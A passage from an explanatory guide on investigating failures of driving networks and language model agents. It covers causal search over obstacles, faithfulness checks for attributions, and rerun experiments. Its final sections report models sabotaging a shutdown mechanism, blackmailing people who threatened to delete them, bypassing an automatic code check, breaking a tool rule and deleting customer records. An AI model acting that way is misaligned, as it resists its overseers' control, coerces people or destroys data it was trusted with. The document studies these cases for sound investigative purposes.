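The figures for 15 obstacles are less precise than they look. The count for an exhaustive search is always a power of two, so the median of 1,152 must be the midpoint between 256 and 2,048. These are the counts for the middle two of the eight crashes, in which the cars had observed eight and eleven obstacles. The saving in any one crash could therefore be much larger or much smaller than two thirds.

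### The October 2026 study

The study that introduced necessary explanations, published in October 2026, is much larger. Yaacov and colleagues used LiteRacer and a more detailed simulator, MetaDrive, each with its own standard network. They created 100 crashes on each of 15 tracks, with 15 to 19 obstacles per crash, and included only crashes in which the car had observed every obstacle. They prevented the search from removing the obstacle the car had hit, so that the answer would be more informative.

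The guided search needed fewer runs than the exhaustive one in every setting, but the difference varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it took 97 runs instead of 447. On MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, it took 324 instead of 340. These counts appear to leave out the 50 runs used to estimate responsibility, since the researchers say that in some MetaDrive settings the guidance did not make up for those extra runs. If so, the guided search needed slightly more runs in total on the curved track.

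The researchers then used necessary explanations to produce counterfactuals. They used a third of the runs to find the explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles those explanations contained. For comparison, they gave the same number of runs to DeCaF and to a random search that moved obstacles without guidance. The table shows how often each method avoided the original crash on MetaDrive with 19 obstacles and 100 runs. Each row covers 20 crashes.

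| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Straight | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Mixed | 80% | 45% | 50% |

Avoiding the crash in LiteRacer was so easy that the new method and the random search both succeeded every time, so the size of the changes is a better comparison. With 400 runs, necessary explanations led to smaller changes than DeCaF in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, counting only crashes for which all three methods found an answer. The random search usually made the largest changes. DeCaF also took longer, for example 22 minutes instead of 15 on one of the long LiteRacer tracks.

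DeCaF did worse than random search in all three rows, which is surprising because Ghazal and colleagues found in their own tests that guided methods beat random search. They designed DeCaF for signals that change over time, such as throttle and brake, not for the positions of 19 obstacles. A hundred runs may also be too few to train its model. The comparison shows that necessary explanations suit this task, but it is not a fair test of DeCaF in general, and the people who ran it had developed the competing method.

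### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

A switch can only remove an obstacle, whereas a real one could have stood half a metre further to the left. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore let the program move obstacles and take account of how far they move. Their distance-weighted responsibility is

1 / (1 + d)

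where d is the distance between the original scene and the closest changed scene that avoids the crash by moving this obstacle, alone or with others. If a tiny shift is enough, the value is close to 1.

In their example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are the only sufficient explanation of the crash. By the older measure, obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 all have a responsibility of 1, because removing any one of them avoids the crash. The new measure separates them:

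| Obstacle | Older responsibility | Distance-weighted responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 |

The value of 0.90 for obstacle 8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, on a scale where the track is 1 wide and 1 long. For obstacle 0, the distance is about 1.8. The three obstacles in the explanation now come first, so the search finds them sooner.

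A sufficient explanation guarantees the crash only when every other obstacle is removed. In the example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 cause the crash on an otherwise empty track. But if the investigator removes only obstacle 0 from the full scene, the car avoids the crash, apparently because obstacles 1 to 6 put it on a different course when obstacle 0 is absent. A sufficient explanation is a good starting point for producing similar failures, but an investigator has to run each new scene to find out whether the car crashes.

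The researchers tested the new measure on the same kinds of track with 10 to 14 obstacles, and it generally led to an explanation in fewer runs than the older measure. They also computed all the explanations of each crash and gave each ranking a higher score the sooner it covered them. The new measure scored higher in 74 of 75 settings and tied in the other. On one narrow track with 12 obstacles, the older measure scored 0.10 and the new one scored 0.45.

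The investigator chooses how to measure distance. Moving a parked van two metres and moving a pedestrian two metres are equal changes on a map, but the pedestrian could easily have been in the new position and the van perhaps could not. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues tried two measures and found largely the same advantage with both.

### From test tracks to real accidents

All the obstacles in the group's experiments stand still, and its causal model assumes that removing one leaves the others where they were. This is true of cones on a track, but often not of people in traffic. For example, a pedestrian may have stepped out because a parked van blocked her view of the car. If the investigator removes the van but keeps her path the same, she walks in front of a car she could have seen.

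The experiments also assume that the same scene always leads to the same result. Real driving software can produce different results from the same scene, so investigators have to run each scene several times, as they do with language model agents. Ten runs without a crash are weaker evidence than they seem, because a car that crashes in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten without crashing.

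Random variation can also cause errors in the search. Suppose the original crash recurs in only 95 per cent of reruns. If the program then removes 200 groups of obstacles that have nothing to do with the crash, about 10 of these removals will seem to have prevented it. The program could then assign a high responsibility to a harmless obstacle. Repeating every run in which a removal seemed to prevent the crash would reveal most of these errors. Even ten repetitions of all 399 runs, at 30 seconds each, would take less than a day and a half.

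The simulator's realism is a more serious problem, because more runs do not fix it. A network that drove on real camera images may react differently to rendered ones. If it fails to detect a pedestrian in the simulator, the cause could be her clothing, as in the accident, or the way the program draws her legs. Editing the real recording avoids some of this problem, but the edited patch may contain traces that a camera would never produce. Errors in the tyre or brake model also matter, especially if the car misses the pedestrian by only a few centimetres.

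Some of these errors show up if the investigator tests the simulator before changing anything that matters:

- The unchanged scene should lead to the same crash, at about the same speed and place. The objects the software detected and the paths it predicted should also match the log from the accident.
- A change that ought to be irrelevant, such as removing a parked car far behind, should leave the outcome as it was.
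- A result should survive small changes to uncertain values, such as the grip of the road.

Recording how close each rerun came to a collision also helps. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* classifies runs by their smallest time to collision and counts anything up to 0.5 as a near-crash. If the car barely avoids the pedestrian in a rerun, a slightly different brake model could produce a collision, so that rerun is weak support for a recommendation.

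If a counterfactual is important enough, investigators can test it with a real car on a closed course. The team that tested CW-Net did this by removing the traffic cone.

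## Checking whether an explanation is true of the network

A rerun shows directly whether one change to the scene would have prevented the crash. Attributions and surrogates need a separate check, because they can look convincing and still be wrong. A heat map may highlight the pedestrian even though changing those pixels hardly affects the output. A correct map can also look absurd, for example when it highlights anglers' fingers because the network uses them to recognise fish.

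An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the network's output actually depended on, whether or not that makes sense to a person. Faithfulness differs from the fidelity of a surrogate model, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Investigators can test faithfulness with several checks, starting with those that take the least effort.

### Repeating the calculation and varying its settings

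SmoothGrad, LIME, Kernel SHAP and D-RISE all use random samples, so a second run with a new seed gives different numbers. In the braking example, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives pedestrian confidence an average gradient of 0.48 over very many noisy copies of the input. With ten copies, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.27, and in about 6 per cent of runs no copy activates the pedestrian-and-speed unit, so pedestrian confidence gets an average gradient of exactly 0. With 1,000 copies, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03.

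If the most important input changes with the random seed, the investigator has probably used too few samples. Using four times as many samples halves the variation. If two inputs still swap places after that, the method cannot separate them and the investigator should report them as tied.

Next, the investigator varies the settings that changed the results in earlier examples, such as the noise level, LIME's width and the reference input. If the main finding holds for only one setting, the investigator has to justify that setting or drop the finding. It also makes sense to explain the camera frames just before and after the chosen one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this field, cites research in which small changes to an input radically changed the explanation.

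An explanation can be correct even if it is unstable, as the jump in the braking network's gradient shows. A method that highlighted the centre of every image would pass all of these checks, but its explanations would be worthless.

### Randomising the weights

A method that explains what a network has learned should give a different result for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heat maps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

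The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without using a network.

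The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The shape of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the unsigned maps stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

The braking example shows how this can happen. If the investigator replaces the two output weights, 2 and −1, with the random numbers −0.7 and 1.3, the gradient at the accident changes from (0, 0, −1) to (0, 0, 1.3). If the signs are ignored, glare is the only important input in both networks, although it lowers the score in the original network and raises it in the randomized one.

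Pedestrian confidence and speed keep their gradient of 0 in this test because their unit was inactive, and no change to the later weights can activate it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make the same point about large networks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If part of an image has no effect on the lower layers, it has no effect on the network's output, so a faithful map should leave that part blank before and after the upper layers change. They also prove that random noise gets an almost perfect score on the usual similarity measure, since two noisy maps have nothing in common. In their comparison, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly when the weights changed but clearly beat the gradient when the researchers covered parts of the image. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, but anyone can check the proof about noise.

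*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and gave clearly different maps for a random network than for the trained one. The 2018 finding about Guided Backpropagation therefore does not hold for every task.

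Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to detectors, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier as one diagnostic among several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating the random network as a null hypothesis, the result expected if there is nothing to find. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, a language model with random weights was given 300 film-review sentences, and some of its internal values correlated with whether the review was positive. This happened because the analysis tested many values without correcting for chance.

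An investigator can apply this idea by making perhaps 20 copies of the network with randomised weights and using the same method to explain the accident with each copy. If the share of attribution on the pedestrian is no larger for the real network than for the copies, the map is not evidence that the network had learned to respond to her. If the share is larger, the method's output depends on the weights but may still misdescribe their effect.

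### Removing the inputs an explanation names

If an explanation identifies the right inputs, removing them should change the output more than removing the same number of random ones. Florez-Zela's comparison of pedestrian maps was a deletion test, which removes the most important parts of an image first. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important parts first. If the identified parts have no more effect than random ones, the explanation may be wrong, or another part of the image may supply the same information. Removing both parts together can show which of these is the case.

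The removal can distort the result, because training does not determine how a network should respond to a street scene full of grey squares. The braking example has the same problem if the investigator replaces pedestrian confidence with 10, a value no detector can produce. The score becomes 2 × (10 + 0.7 − 1) − 0.1 = 19.3, although it cannot exceed 2 in normal use.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was right 76.68 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information. The original network failed largely because it had never learned to deal with such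 pictures.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the network after each removal. They tested 18 versions of the common methods on three collections of images, which required making 540 altered datasets and training five new networks on each. The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Only VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy maps, clearly did better than random.

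This is strong evidence against trusting a map just because it comes from a well-known method. However, the retrained network is not the one that was driving, so the test shows which pixels are useful for the task rather than which ones the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that accuracy after retraining depends on how much information about the label is left in the altered images. For example, a pedestrian-shaped hole still shows that someone was there. Later methods, such as ROAD, described in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), are therefore meant to improve on a fixed replacement colour.

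The choice of replacement still matters in recent work. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven methods on a network that classifies breast scans. They removed parts of 116 test scans in four ways. Three replaced the removed parts with another value: "black" and "white", which were beyond any values in the scans, and "darkest value", which was the lowest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the removed patches out of the network's calculation. The table shows the average confidence during deletion, where lower is better.

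| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Even the best methods look hardly better than chance with black patches, but the same maps do much better than a random order with attention masking. The network was right in only 57 per cent of cases, and the study covers a single task, so the ranking of the methods may not apply to a car, though the effect of the choice of replacement probably does. Attention masking works only for transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

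*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance. The changes must be of a kind that appeared in the network's training, so covering a pedestrian with grey is not a valid test unless the developers trained the network with covered images. Most driving networks would probably need a different test, such as filling the area with road surface from another frame of the same recording.

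Investigators can also make the same edit on an empty stretch of road. If the output changes just as much, the edit itself probably caused the change. They can compare the network's internal activations before and after the edit as well, because *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that an altered image can produce the expected output through a different internal route.

Some checks are too easy to pass to be informative. Attributions from integrated gradients always add up to the difference in output, and Sarpong and Commey note that methods with this property pass a test of it trivially. A correct total shows that the computer did the arithmetic properly, but it doesn't show whether the individual shares are useful.

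### Comparing methods

People who work with explanations rarely rely on one method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees looked mainly at which inputs came out on top, in what order and with what sign. They did not compare the numbers themselves, since different methods use different scales. The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is

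feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

For the braking accident, the gradient ranks glare first, while integrated gradients with a clear pedestrian as the reference ranks pedestrian confidence first. Their agreement at k = 1 is therefore 0, although neither result is wrong.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on news articles, photographs and two tables of personal data. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement about single pixels (0.001). Investigators should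 therefore compare whole objects or regions where they can.

The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 per cent of the responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Newer work explains some of this disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to interactions between inputs and to inputs that vary together, and searches for regions in which the methods agree. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with the same predictions can have substantially different attributions, especially if one is a decision tree and the other a linear formula. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at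 once. Rankings differ between equally good models, so a ranking that is faithful to each model cannot be the same for all of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which inputs matter in general, but less serious after an accident, because the investigator has to explain only one network.

If two methods disagree despite using the same reference and inputs, the investigator should look for an interaction between inputs and test both answers on the network. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar methods can make the same mistake. Developers can also train a network so that different methods agree in explaining it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes.

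### Planting a known cause

Nobody has a list of the correct attributions for a real network. An investigator can get around this by training a network on artificial data in which the useful inputs are known. Hooker and colleagues used data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy soon fell, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained the network after each round of deletions, accuracy fell only after all the useless inputs, 75 per cent of the total, were gone.

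To test an explanation method on a braking network, the investigator could train a copy of the network further on images in which a small coloured mark always means "brake". The investigator would then check that the copy uses the mark, by adding it to images of empty roads and removing it from other images, and run the explanation method on the copy. If the method does not rank the mark highest, it has missed a real cause, so its failure to highlight the pedestrian in the accident is weak evidence that the network ignored the pedestrian. If it scores other areas just as highly as the mark, it produces false leads.

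A colleague should prepare several copies of the network, some without the planted mark, and not tell the investigator which are which. Otherwise the investigator might adjust the settings until the mark appears. Passing this test is still limited evidence, because a bright mark is easier to find than a fault spread over many features. The planted cause should therefore be about as small and faint as the suspected one.

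### What an attribution cannot prove

Some failures remain however carefully the investigator runs the method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attribution alone can tell someone about how the output would respond to changes near the case. Its theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the correct total. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

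The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The reference, or at least some of the background cases, lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The network could be any member of a family rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Large ReLU networks meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, a test based on the attribution satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

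Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent. Both are for the least favourable network in the family. Deciding by coin toss gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

Two functions of a single input show why:

- f(x) = x
- h(x) = 4x − 6 · max(0, x − 0.5)

The functions f and h are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With 0 as the reference, any complete method gives the input x = 1 an attribution of 1 for both functions. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and h falls to 0.8. Someone who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether a higher input would raise or lower the output.

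A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also measured how attribution methods do on average. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on single pixels of images.

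The theorem covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear, which is narrower than some later summaries suggest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for example, cites it as showing that no attribution method has the properties people want. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably detects whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. The theorem does not make a completed attribution false. Integrated gradients correctly divided the difference in output between the accident and a clear pedestrian, but it would be a mistake to read that division as a prediction of what a change would do.

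One way to test whether the output is sensitive to a group of ten pixels is to run the network with many different values for those pixels. In one example, about 20,000 runs detect a real effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never report a false one, if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. At 0.05 seconds per run, that takes about 17 minutes. However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can check a whole image this way.

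### Explanations from an interested party

So far the investigator has been trying to find the truth. A carmaker facing a lawsuit, or a supplier who made the detector, may prefer one answer to another. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in such situations. Their argument runs as follows:

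1. A complicated network has no single true reason for a decision that a method could recover.
2. Many methods, settings and reference cases are therefore defensible, and they give different explanations.
3. The party that provides the explanation can choose among them and pick the one that suits it.
4. An outsider cannot show that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

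Their examples come from tables of personal data. For a typical credit model with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant, such as a higher income or a shorter loan. The provider can also influence the explanation by choosing which model to use. On one medical dataset, a linear formula and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of the predictions, but their SHAP explanations for the same prediction could be quite different. On another dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

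In the braking example, the choice of reference offers the same freedom. Without miscalculating, the detector's supplier could use the all-zero reference and blame glare, while the maker of the braking network could use a clear pedestrian as the reference and blame the detector's low confidence.

Developers can also build a model so that common methods give misleading explanations of its decisions while the decisions themselves stay the same. Bordt and colleagues note that a review of the code could reveal some deliberate manipulation. It is much harder to object to an ordinary choice of method or training data that happens to favour the company.

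The first step of the argument is less of a problem in accident investigation than elsewhere. A decision may have no single reason, but whether the car would have braked with a pedestrian confidence of 0.6 has a definite answer. Someone giving a selective explanation can hide that answer only as long as nobody else can run the network.

### Fixed settings, independent access and opposing experts

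One reply to Bordt and colleagues is to commit to the method, settings and reference before anyone sees a result. Psychologists adopted this practice, called pre-registration, after many published findings turned out to be false. In the braking example, the earlier rule that the car must brake in the reference case would exclude the all-zero reference, but it would still allow a pedestrian confidence of 1 or 0.5. If neither reference includes glare, low confidence accounts for 93 per cent of the difference in score when the reference confidence is 1 and 80 per cent when it is 0.5, so the main finding is the same with both.

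Pre-registration does not help much if the company writes the plan. Its engineers know the network well, so they may be able to predict which settings will favour the company, or may already have tried the settings in private. The investigating authority should therefore choose the settings and give its reasons. Even then, the authority cannot undo choices the company made when it built the network.

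Independent access deals with more of the problem. Bordt and colleagues distinguish an examiner who can only submit inputs and receive outputs from one who also has the code and training data. They conclude that the company's explanations are useless to either examiner, because even the first can test the decisions directly. This conclusion is too strong for a network that receives camera images. An examiner can test every input of a credit model with 20 inputs, but not every combination of six million pixel values. An attribution or a surrogate can suggest which cases to test.

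Access is useful only if it is to the right network. If the company runs the queries on its own computers, the examiner should include some recorded moments whose outputs are already in the vehicle's log, without saying which they are. A preserved copy with a matching hash is better, because the company then cannot substitute another version.

The third reply is to let each side appoint an expert and have both experts use several methods. The experts will probably disagree, and the practitioners whom Krishna and colleagues studied had no accepted way to resolve such disagreements. Counting the methods that support each side would not help, since SHAP and integrated gradients share the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. A party could also run ten methods and present only the four that support its case, so each expert should have to disclose every analysis.

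The dispute is easier to settle if the experts have to turn their explanations into predictions and test them on the preserved network. In the braking example, an expert who says that glare prevented the braking has to predict that the car will brake once the glare is removed, and a single run disproves this. An expert who blames the detector's low confidence can predict that the car will brake at a confidence of 0.6, and a run confirms this.

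## Investigating decisions by language model agents

The braking network always gives the same score for the same inputs, so a single run could settle a dispute about it. A language model, a neural network trained to continue a text, can respond differently each time it receives the same input. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A different pick early on can change the rest of the text.

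A language model agent is a program that lets such a model act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending emails. The program adds the result of each action to the text, and the model continues from there. By the time something goes wrong, the input may be as long as several books. It contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, the tool results and the model's own earlier output. Many models also write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This gives investigators a stated reason, which the braking network never produced, but the stated reason may leave out what changed the outcome.

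### Changing one instruction and comparing frequencies

For an agent, local sensitivity analysis means changing a whole instruction or fact and measuring how often the behaviour occurs:

1. Restore the recorded text and files from just before the decision.
2. Run the agent many times without changing anything, to find out how often the behaviour recurs.
3. Change one instruction or fact and run the agent as many times again.
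4. Label every run by a rule fixed in advance, and compare the frequencies.

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers has instructions to free up disk space before the nightly backup, and it deletes customer records. When an investigator reruns the agent 100 times, it deletes customer records in 62 runs. The investigator then adds an instruction to delete only temporary files, and to stop and report if that does not free enough space. With this addition, the agent deletes customer records in 18 of 100 runs.

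The difference is 44 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the investigator repeated the experiment, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.062

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, on either side of the 44-point difference, so it runs from about 32 to 56 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and the unclear instruction was a cause of the deletions. It wasn't the only cause, because 18 runs still went wrong with the clearer instruction. The investigator can't tell whether the clearer instruction would have prevented the actual deletion. If the clearer instruction never causes a deletion, it prevents 44 out of every 62 deletions, or about 71 per cent.

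A small number of runs gives an imprecise estimate. If the agent deleted records in 6 of 10 runs of one version and 2 of 10 runs of the other, the interval for the difference would stretch from about 1 to 79 percentage points. Rare behaviour requires many more runs. If the agent deletes records in 1 per cent of runs and a change halves that rate, the investigator needs about 4,700 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

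As with a simulated scene, the investigator should also try edits that ought to be irrelevant, such as adding a sentence about the office address. On average, one in 20 of these edits will produce an interval that excludes zero.

The labels need checking too. If a language model labelled the runs and got 10 per cent of each kind wrong, the measured rates would be about 60 and 24 per cent, and the difference would shrink from 44 percentage points to 35. Thomson built Prism, a tool that automates controlled changes of this kind, and used it to find a flaw in the scoring programs of a published test of agent behaviour.

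Reruns, like replays, depend on preserved records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), an article that calls this work "model forensics", lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. These may not be enough if the agent used live websites, which may have changed since. The article suggests having a language model simulate the missing responses, but the agent might behave differently if the simulation is unconvincing.

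### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes an attempt to find the cause in a similar test with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that requesting the next one would shut down the machine, so obeying would prevent the model from submitting any answers.

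The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| Version | Model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown only after the answers were in | 100% |

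The researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the first figure does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in 93 per cent of runs.

The researchers got their hypothesis from the model's written reasoning. Whenever the model did not follow the instruction to allow a shutdown, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. They concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them, and that this test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. The last two rows support this conclusion, since the threat of replacement made no difference and the resistance disappeared when the conflict was removed. The clearest instructions also eliminated resistance in 500 runs each of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

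However, the change from 84 to 100 per cent has more than one possible cause. The new wording also included an instruction to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes accepted the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. Even if a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

Palisade's later experiments had more mixed results. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown. Clearer instructions reduced this, but the models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. The Google DeepMind team also found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than their own. Investigators should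 therefore report the exact text they used, because "we clarified the instruction" can describe changes with different effects.

A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the model may still recognise shutdown as an obstacle to its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction. The clarification would then suppress the behaviour without removing its cause. One of the researchers replied that the model's reasoning about this particular task is enough to explain the results, which they do not regard as evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both explanations are consistent with the table and differ mainly in what they predict for situations that no instruction covers. An investigator who wants to recommend more than a new wording would have to test such situations.

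### Other causes found by changing the setting

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less alarming explanation. In one, Hopman and colleagues studied a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. An instruction in the test told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing this instruction reduced the rate of blackmail from 86 to 18 per cent. In another, Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool after that tool had stopped working properly. It followed the rule once the instructions covered what to do if the tool broke. The article gathers these cases to argue for closer investigation, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour has a harmless explanation.

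The article also describes an investigation that tested several predictions. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to make a small change to a software library. An automatic check blocked the change because the library already contained many errors. The model was supposed to fix them all, but in 13 per cent of runs it bypassed the check, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

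The researchers first reduced the number of errors, and the bypass rate fell steadily. Next, they described the situation to the model as someone else's problem and asked what to do. It never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it probably had not misunderstood the task. They then let it choose how widely a reviewer should check its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrower review after bypassing the check, although a model that was hiding something might have been. They concluded that the model tended to avoid laborious work, but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly acting against its developer. They added that the last result could have other explanations, such as the model recognising the test.

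*Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper on the same method, explains that several tests are necessary because nobody has access to the true reason for an action. The standard of evidence is therefore agreement between independent experiments. According to *Why Did My Model Do That*, investigators can sometimes find a simple decisive factor, but this is much harder in more complex settings.

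### Resampling single steps of reasoning

Changing an instruction shows that it mattered, but not where in the run it took effect. To look for that point, an investigator can keep the recorded reasoning up to a given sentence and have the model write the rest many times. If the server agent deletes records in 62 per cent of continuations that start just before a sentence and 95 per cent of those that start just after it, the decision was largely settled by the end of that sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed reasoning sentence by sentence in *Thought Anchors* and found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows. These sentences usually state a plan or backtrack from an earlier step.

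In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a blackmail test. They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A model may express a deleted idea again a few lines later, so they also kept replacing sentences until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. Then they compared the outcomes with and without the idea.

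Sentences about self-preservation usually did not return after being replaced one to four times, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes, 0.003 is roughly the difference between 50 and 54 per cent. Sentences containing a plan had a larger effect.

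Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences were mostly rationalisations and did not drive the blackmail. The experiment is good evidence that the sentences had little effect, but weaker evidence about whether self-preservation was a motive. The circumstances that prompted those sentences were still in the model's instructions and could influence the outcome even if the model didn't mention them. Changing those circumstances would test the motive more directly.

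They also compared two ways of inserting a sentence, such as one expressing doubt. One was to insert a sentence that was handwritten or taken from another run. The other was to let the model continue from the recorded point until it produced a sentence with the required meaning. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next lines in 24.5 per cent of the blackmail cases, compared with 11.4 per cent for the model's own. The model's own sentences also changed the final decision far more. If inserting a foreign sentence does not change the output, the reason may be that the edit is unnatural, as with a grey patch in a street scene.

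### How far to trust the written reasoning

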